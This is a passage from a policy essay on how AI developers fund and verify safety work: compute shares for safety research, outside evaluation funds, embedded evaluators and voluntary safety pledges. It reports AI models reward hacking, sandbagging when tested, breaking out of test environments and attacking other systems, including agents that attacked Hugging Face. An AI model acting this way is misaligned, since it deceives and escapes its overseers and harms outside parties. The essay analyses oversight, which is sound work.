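If customers can use all of it, their share of compute jumps to 95% when the period ends. Each month of delay then deprives them of a lot of service, so it is better to take compute from them during the 18 months. This removes 0.084 units of danger per unit of lost service, against 0.062 for compute taken from capability research. If customers can't use any of it, perhaps because hardware built for training suits them badly, their share stays at 45%. Delay then deprives them of little service, and capability research becomes the better source, at 0.111 units. The two sources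 are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

Taking compute from capability research is also a better choice when capability research already has a very large share, or when customers have already given up a lot of service. Research slows by less than the cut in its compute, so even halving its share in the baseline delays the end of the period by only about four months, and each percentage point matters less the larger the share is. Customers find each further cut more painful than the last. If they could lose service worth 34.5% of what they normally get over the period, capability research would be the better source whatever happened to the chips afterwards.

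Gan believes Anthropic may be in this position. The model's result changes once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, and by Gan's reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. But elsewhere in the paper, Gan puts paying customers' maximum share at 27–38%, and the top of that range leaves only 62% for other uses, which is below the threshold. Those uses also include safety research and the company's everyday use of its own models, so capability research could take well under 64%.

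In the main result, the regulator lets customers lose about two months' worth of average service. This would allow a steady safety share of nearly 15% instead of 5%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers the risk further, because knowledge gained at the start reduces all later danger. With customers accepting this loss and the work concentrated early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves these results by less than one percentage point.

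These falls follow from Gan's assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Assuming that safety research works well leads to the result that more of it helps. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumed, slowing capability research would lose its advantage, because the harm from the extra months of exposure would outweigh the benefit of the extra knowledge. The model also has only one developer, which obeys the regulator perfectly, and in the baseline the danger ends after the 18 months.

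The comparison between customers and capability research is more useful than the percentages because it changes much less when Gan alters the assumptions about danger. It also bears on a proposal from the think tank IFP, which suggests that governments should encourage companies to move resources out of automated AI research if it crosses a danger threshold. Those resources would go either to serving customers and building new applications or to research that makes further automation safer.

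Gan's work also gives some support to fixed-share rules like the one-third proposal, though not to one third as the specific share. In the model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, as long as that research doesn't also advance capability.

### What companies have promised and reported

OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team doing this work with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

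Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of its compute each year, because "to date" fixed the amount in 2023. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If its stock of compute grew at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two years and 0.25% after four. A promise of 20% of the compute OpenAI had each year would have been far more demanding, and many readers probably thought OpenAI meant this.

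Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. It also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

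Press accounts differ on what Anthropic measured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6–12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", and Scripps News described the figures the same way. This is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute as two separate measurements. Infobae lists the safety work as alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations. Gan reads the 6% as a share of research compute.

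Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. Taking 6% of it would therefore overstate what Anthropic spends on safety research.

A single week is also weak evidence. If Anthropic was in the middle of a large training run in July, the safety share would have been unusually low, and in a quiet week it could have been much higher. Still, the figure comes from inside a frontier developer, and outsiders can compare it with later reports. It is less than a fifth of the share that Bengio and his co-authors asked for.

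OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had moved 5–10% of its compute to safety. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's figure because it covers only the compute that was moved. To work out the total share that goes to safety, an outsider would need to know how much compute safety had before, and whether the percentage referred to all of OpenAI's chips or only those used for research.

Staff numbers are another measure, useful where research depends more on people than on chips. By November 2026 Anthropic had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving "over 100 more", according to Daily Sabah. The company did this while delaying its next large training run. Calculating the share of staff these moves represent would require the total size of the workforce, and the figures combine researchers who study alignment with engineers who protect computers against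 theft. Transfers can also be temporary. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but only until their teams met set goals, which most had done by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### What counts as safety spending

A developer with a research budget of $10 billion a year, not counting the cost of serving customers, would spend $0.6 billion on safety at 6% and $3.3 billion at one third. To meet the one-third proposal, a developer spending 6% would have to find another $2.7 billion a year for safety research or change what it counts as safety research.

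Monitoring is the easiest addition. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. This adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). If the developer in the example used a similar system on $5 billion of its research, it would spend an extra $1 billion. Suppose it also spends $0.5 billion of its existing budget on security and $1.6 billion on work that makes its models both safer and easier to sell.

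| What the developer counts as safety | Safety spending | Research budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research | $0.6 billion | $10 billion | 6% |
| Monitoring as well | $1.6 billion | $11 billion | 15% |
| Security as well | $2.1 billion | $11 billion | 19% |
| Work that also improves products as well | $3.7 billion | $11 billion | 34% |

The company's share now exceeds a third, although it has not funded any additional alignment experiments. The amounts are invented, but each kind of work exists, and there are reasonable arguments for counting all of it.

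Running a monitor every day protects people, but it is an operating cost and teaches researchers little about how to build a better one. Designing a monitor and finding out how models evade it are research. A developer that reported its spending on both as a single figure could appear to be investing heavily in new knowledge when most of the money went to running monitors.

Security is harder to classify. Criminals who steal a dangerous model can remove its safeguards, so preventing theft matters for public safety. It also protects the company's most valuable property, which any sensible business would pay to do. Anthropic's 150 engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, which customers want whether or not they worry about AI. One option is to count only work the company would not have done for commercial reasons, but outsiders would struggle to establish which work that is.

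Anthropic's account of its work in 2026 shows that safety work can also improve the product. Models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, called training environments. In some of these, a model can earn a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In April Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks and other faults. Repairing the flagged environments should produce a model that cheats less, which is good for safety, and that finishes its work, which is good for sales.

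The company also did research that was clearly separate from product development. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, to study the effects. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The experiment helps explain where dangerous behaviour comes from, and the model has no commercial use.

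Anthropic's rule of counting evenly mixed work as capability research is strict. Westover and Sheffield (2026) also argue for strictness in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, because they want a definition that would still work if companies reframed their activities to get around it. They think wrongly counting some work as capability research does less harm than letting capability research pass as safety. The most robust definition would treat everything an AI company does as capability work, but a company would then get no credit for moving chips to safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude narrowly defined safety work and product development from their definition, and they don't worry much about activities that use little compute.

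It makes sense to be equally strict about what counts toward a minimum share of safety research, because a company under pressure to reach a target has an incentive to relabel its existing work as safety research. The drawback is that a developer that builds safety into its ordinary training may look worse than one that keeps it in a separate department.

Publishing the categories separately would avoid some of these disputes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research such as safety, and 4% to classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests and answers. Anyone can then calculate the share using their own definition. In this example, safety and other non-capability work makes up about 6% of research compute, or 11% if classifiers count.

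Larsen and Dean also show what the company might report after a deliberate slowdown. Capability research falls to 19% of compute, and other research rises to 11%. Other research then makes up 37% of research compute, more than a third, mainly because capability research has shrunk. A developer could therefore meet the 2023 proposal by doing less of the work that creates the danger, without finding billions of dollars in new funding. Most of the freed compute in this example goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%.

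These figures are of little use if companies can make them up. Anthropic chose to report compute partly because it is among the easiest parts of AI research to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly publish reports on how they use their compute and that outside auditors check them. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden chips elsewhere. Otherwise a developer could report a large safety share in one data centre while running its capability research in a hidden one.

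Counting chips is easier than determining what kind of research they are used for. Cloud providers can already tell whether a machine is training a model or answering customers' questions, but Gan notes that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. The computers may be doing almost the same thing in both cases, so an auditor would need to understand the purpose of each experiment.

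## Paying for outside research and evaluation without controlling it

Researchers who work for the same developer tend to share assumptions about where the danger lies, and the company decides which of their results to publish. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would leave responsibility for safety with the companies. In September 2026 he said that companies shouldn't release a product unless they are confident it is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That is sound advice, but it doesn't help when a company is confident and wrong. Developers recognize this risk, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outsiders.

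### What outsiders need

Outside researchers need money, compute, access to models and permission to publish. Most of the money goes to staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has to compete with the developers for talent, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained.

Outsiders can't run some experiments because they lack the compute. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be highly capable at biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big AI companies could have run that experiment. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and improved the procedure in response to some of their comments, but the reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI's results.

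The public version of a model is often the wrong one to test. If it refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards. OpenAI has therefore given some testers versions without those safeguards. The company has let others read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can reveal sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly because it has noticed it is being tested.

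Testers have had the least freedom over publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treat whatever they discover by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit it to those two grounds. METR and others have published reports after such a review. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports testers' findings in its system cards, the documents describing each new model, "where possible and relevant".

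### The size of the funds

Companies have announced very large charitable pledges, but the funds that are definitely for safety research are small.

| Fund | Amount | Who chooses the projects | Part for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Over $10 million | Meridian Institute, with an advisory committee that includes company experts | All |
| Alignment Project (first grants 2026) | Over £27 million | UK AI Security Institute, with an expert advisory board | All |
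| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 pledge | $25 billion, no deadline | The foundation | No figure |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 pledge | $1 billion over a year | The foundation | No figure |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund (2026) | $200 million | Unclear at launch | None |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors funded the AI Safety Fund, according to *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent $10 million, about the size of the fund, on compute and infrastructure roughly every two hours. The fund dates from 2023, when the companies were much smaller, so the comparison is a little unfair. But private donors now give far more to single organisations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant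 in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

The Alignment Project is larger and has more donors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other donors include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. In February 2026 the fund awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Even if those projects received the whole fund, they would average only £450,000 each. The Alignment Project also gives researchers access to compute.

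The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised hundreds of times as much as those two funds combined. Its $1 billion for 2026–27 is for life sciences and health, and for softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. Its $25 billion pledge is for similar causes. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs a programme on "AI resilience", which might pay for safety research. If 1% of the $25 billion went to safety research, the field would get $250 million, many times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

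The foundation's past giving is small by comparison. OpenAI's nonprofit gave out $7.6 million in 2024. In December 2025 it announced another $40.5 million, or 0.16% of the $25 billion, for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity.

Anthropic's $200 million is for research on jobs and the economy, including trials of public policies. Another $150 million funds a fellowship that helps people early in their careers bring AI's benefits to American communities, WTOP reported. Both may be good causes, but neither funds research into whether AI models are dangerous.

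A gift of shares also poses a problem because its value depends on the company's success. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025, so the foundation would lose money if a researcher it funded showed that the company's models were too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares has the same problem.

### Whether funders bias results

The best-known evidence comes from tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status.

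The effect in medicine is much smaller but still clear. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

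Studies of industry funding in AI research have mostly measured how common it is, not its effect on results. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked at AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows that many researchers have a possible conflict of interest, but not that any of them changed a finding.

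A paid evaluation of an AI model is similar to a company-funded drug trial. Both test the funder's own product, and a bad result can cost the funder a lot of money. AI evaluation may be more open to bias, because a drug trial usually has to state in advance what counts as success, while AI evaluators still have no settled standards and must rely more on judgement.

The comparison with tobacco companies is weaker for alignment grants. A researcher who finds a better way to detect lying by AI models doesn't threaten any particular product, and the company can use the method. AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, also say publicly that their technology is dangerous. Any bias could lead researchers to overstate the danger as well as understate it, since a report that a model is alarmingly capable may impress investors.

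Funders can also influence research by choosing the questions, even if they don't affect any individual result. For example, a researcher funded to study unemployment will not discover that AI agents can switch off the systems that monitor them, however honest the research is.

### Keeping donors away from the results

As a safeguard, a company can give the money to a separate body that chooses the projects. The Meridian Institute does this for the AI Safety Fund, although company experts sit on its advisory committee. These experts are useful because they know which problems matter inside a frontier developer, but they may steer money away from questions that would embarrass their employers. They could comment on whether a project is feasible and leave the final choice to others. One of the seven members of the Alignment Project's advisory board works for a frontier developer, Google DeepMind.

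Pooling money from several donors makes it harder for any one of them to punish a researcher. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project over an awkward finding, about four fifths of the money would remain. Pooling helps less when the donors have the same interests. All four companies behind the AI Safety Fund sell AI, and none of them would welcome evidence that the whole industry should slow down. A compulsory levy would protect researchers better than pooling, because a company could not cut its payment after a bad report.

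The researcher's right to publish has to be in the contract before the work begins, because a company that has already seen a damaging result has less reason to agree to it. A reasonable contract lets the company remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it also lets the researcher say publicly that something was removed and how much it matters. Otherwise, readers could mistake a heavily censored report for a complete one.

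Evaluators can also refuse fees from the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations, and it cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the results.

In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The signatories say that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. The letter does not rule out an ordinary fee, but an evaluator that charges one still wants the next contract. Evidence from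 medicine suggests that funding can influence conclusions even when nobody pays for a particular result.

Only organisations with generous donors can afford to refuse fees, and those donors may have strong opinions about AI. Anthropic thinks that in the long term the money for evaluators "should come from pooled or government sources".

### The promise of embedded evaluators

An outsider who tests a finished model cannot see how the company trained it or what staff worried about along the way. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models' alignment during and after training. Altman pledged the same access at OpenAI.

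The two companies have since named six organisations, and METR works with both.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff; publishes without approval, with limited redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
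| Accenture | Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; limited access so far |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
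| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR planned to use its own funds at Anthropic. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides it with compute, devices and a workspace. Goodfire's role seems much closer to contract work, as Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Its work could still make models safer, but the public should not treat that work as an independent check.

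### The Accenture deal

Accenture, a consulting company, was the first evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company "expects to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. This is a forecast of each company's spending, not a contract price, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

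The companies also describe the money differently. Anthropic says it is for capacity "in this area", meaning embedded evaluation, while Accenture's press release describes it as investment "in AI safety", a much broader category that could include safety research Anthropic was going to do anyway. The sum averages $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Accenture also includes the standard warning that such forward-looking statements are not promises.

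Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, the company it is evaluating. The two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The researchers' letter opposes this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic later wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture had revenues of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it would survive losing Anthropic's fees, but the team whose jobs depend on the contract might feel less secure.

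### What the evaluators may see and publish

METR's agreement with Anthropic has the strongest terms. METR's six staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

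Anthropic did not offer such terms at first. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic also plans to give most evaluators less than METR gets. Evaluators on its lowest tier, where SecureBio is now, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Only evaluators on the top tier get access like an employee's.

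OpenAI's terms are weaker. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November, it said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. These include source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

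The rules on talking to staff are especially restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee could therefore warn Apollo about a manager's decision only with the company's knowledge. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

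The evaluators won some useful rights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

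OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Those are fair points about a pilot, and some of the restrictions protect real secrets. But Altman had promised employee-like access, which OpenAI has not provided. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back.

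What OpenAI's four evaluators study may matter more than the missing Slack messages. All four are studying models or the tests and monitors around them. Mowshowitz points out that none is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. The evaluators could do excellent work without finding out whether OpenAI's managers ignored a warning.

Time also limits outside evaluation, because even complete access to a company's records is of limited use to a team that doesn't have time to read them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The article is critical, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the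 analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

Refusing company money does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that many METR staff would have to withdraw if they were accountants auditing a company, since the rules for auditors cover personal relationships as well as money. He also thinks that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

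Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a government supervisor, since Anthropic can end their arrangement and a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. The arrangement is still worth having, because METR can publish what it finds before that happens, and throwing METR out would itself warn the public. An outside review had already estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was speeding up sharply, which is not the reassurance one would expect from a captured evaluator. The social ties are harder to avoid while so few people understand frontier models. Excluding everyone with friends at the big AI companies would rule out many of the people best able to do the work.

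The prospect of a job creates a similar problem. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody mentions a job. People who work for funders have the same incentive. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, and Jacob Trefethen left Open Philanthropy to run the OpenAI Foundation's work on health. Neither move was improper, and companies benefit from hiring people who take the risks seriously, but each move leaves outside organisations with less expertise.

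The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former evaluator may not work for the company they assessed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such periods in its rules, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. A period of a few weeks would make little difference to someone considering a large salary. A year or two would protect better but would also make evaluation a less attractive career, and METR already has to compete with the developers for staff.

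## Public pledges and how well companies have kept them

AI companies have made four major joint safety pledges since 2023, all brokered by governments. The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | Test models, protect weights, share and publish information about risks | None; they last until regulation replaces them | Nobody |
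| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; do not build or release a model whose risks exceed its thresholds | Frameworks due before a summit in France in February 2025 | Companies report on themselves |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) | 6 companies | Set up four layers of controls and audits | None | An outside auditor that each company finds for itself |
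| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | 10 companies, 6 governments, 4 civil-society groups | Disclose risks, allow independent tests, report serious incidents, be able to shut models down | None | Independent experts, under a common framework that nobody has written yet |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four pledges. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and xAI signed only the Seoul commitments and the Accord.

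### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments were narrower than they sounded. In the version that seven companies signed in July 2023, the model-specific commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have released a model they covered. By September, when eight more companies signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covered any model more powerful overall than the company's own best. This was an improvement, but it still left out smaller models that were unusually good at a dangerous task, such as designing viruses.

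The Seoul commitments contain the boldest promise of the four pledges. Companies agreed to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. They also agreed to publish the details before the next summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. But each company chooses its own thresholds and could set them so high that no model ever reaches them. Some signatories also had little left to do, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on those frameworks.

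### The Accord's four layers

The Accord's first layer is a set of internal controls. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. The other three layers are checks on those controls by an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members, which receives all the reports.

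If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the controls should detect the escape. If they fail, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should notice anything the team missed. The board committee should then make sure the company repairs the controls.

The four layers include no capability threshold and no promise to delay, so the company could keep training the model in the meantime or release it the following week. They cover whether a company's controls work, so a company with weak controls that work as intended could pass every audit.

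Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Accenture, which does other business with Anthropic, could probably qualify as an auditor. The signatories hope that the four layers will give the public confidence, but the auditor and the internal team both report to the board, and no layer requires the company to publish what they find.

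The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of these gaps, although meetings between rivals raise antitrust questions. Microsoft will not be bound by the results. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain who would sit on it or what it could do.

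### The Paris Call

Signatories of the Paris Call promise to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format and to collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Each company now describes its tests in its own way, so a reader can rarely tell which of two models is more dangerous. A common format would make such comparisons much easier. Developers also agree to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build ways to interrupt them. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

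The list of signatories is weaker than the text. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) names the ten companies, including Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes AI video. Neither is a frontier developer. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it four months earlier. The United States sent its treasury secretary to the meeting but did not sign, and neither did China. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

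### Scoring the White House commitments

The two pledges from 2026 are too new to judge, but Wang, Huang and colleagues have thoroughly reviewed the 2023 commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken from the White House text, and gives every company a 1 or a 0 on each.

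One of the 30 phrases is "empowering trust and safety teams". To earn the point, a company had to say it had such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Wang and colleagues searched each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. Two of them then scored each company separately, and each had to support the score with a source and a quotation.

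Google and Inflection earned the point because they built trust and safety checks into their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Amazon described training employees on fairness and privacy but did not show that a safety team had any power, so it scored 0. Anthropic wrote that speeding up safety work was a company-wide goal, and it also scored 0. The point added 3.3 percentage points to a company's total score.

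Companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
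| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses) | 35% |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

The 92% figure overstates how well the companies did. Half of them did not make models that produce images or audio, and the scorers gave these companies full marks because they had nothing to label. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, would have dropped from 43% to 35%.

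The 17% score for protecting model weights is the most worrying result, because a stolen model could be dangerous. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them largely do not develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them, but Meta, which does develop them, also scored zero.

### What the scores cannot show

Companies got no credit for safeguards they did not disclose. Anthropic's policy described tools for managing access to its systems but did not state that it restricted access to model weights, so it did not get the point for restricting access. It would be very surprising if Anthropic let any employee copy its most valuable property. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. The 17% score therefore shows that outsiders could not check how well companies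 protected their weights, and it may be a poor measure of how easy the weights were to steal.

Scores based on disclosure can also be too high, because a company that wrote an excellent policy and ignored it would score as well as one that followed it. Anthropic, for example, earned a point for having a programme to detect insider threats because its policy indicated that one existed, but nobody tested whether the programme worked.

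Vague promises are easy to keep. The companies committed to "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited useful steps even when a company was also doing something that undermined the commitment, because otherwise they would have had to judge each company's whole record on children from a two-word pledge.

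The vagueness also made scoring harder. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest together. The team calls 76% substantial agreement, but two people deciding by coin toss would have agreed about half the time. The team names the commitments' ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements.

Finally, the scores cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company selling a model would advertise the model's abilities even without a pledge.

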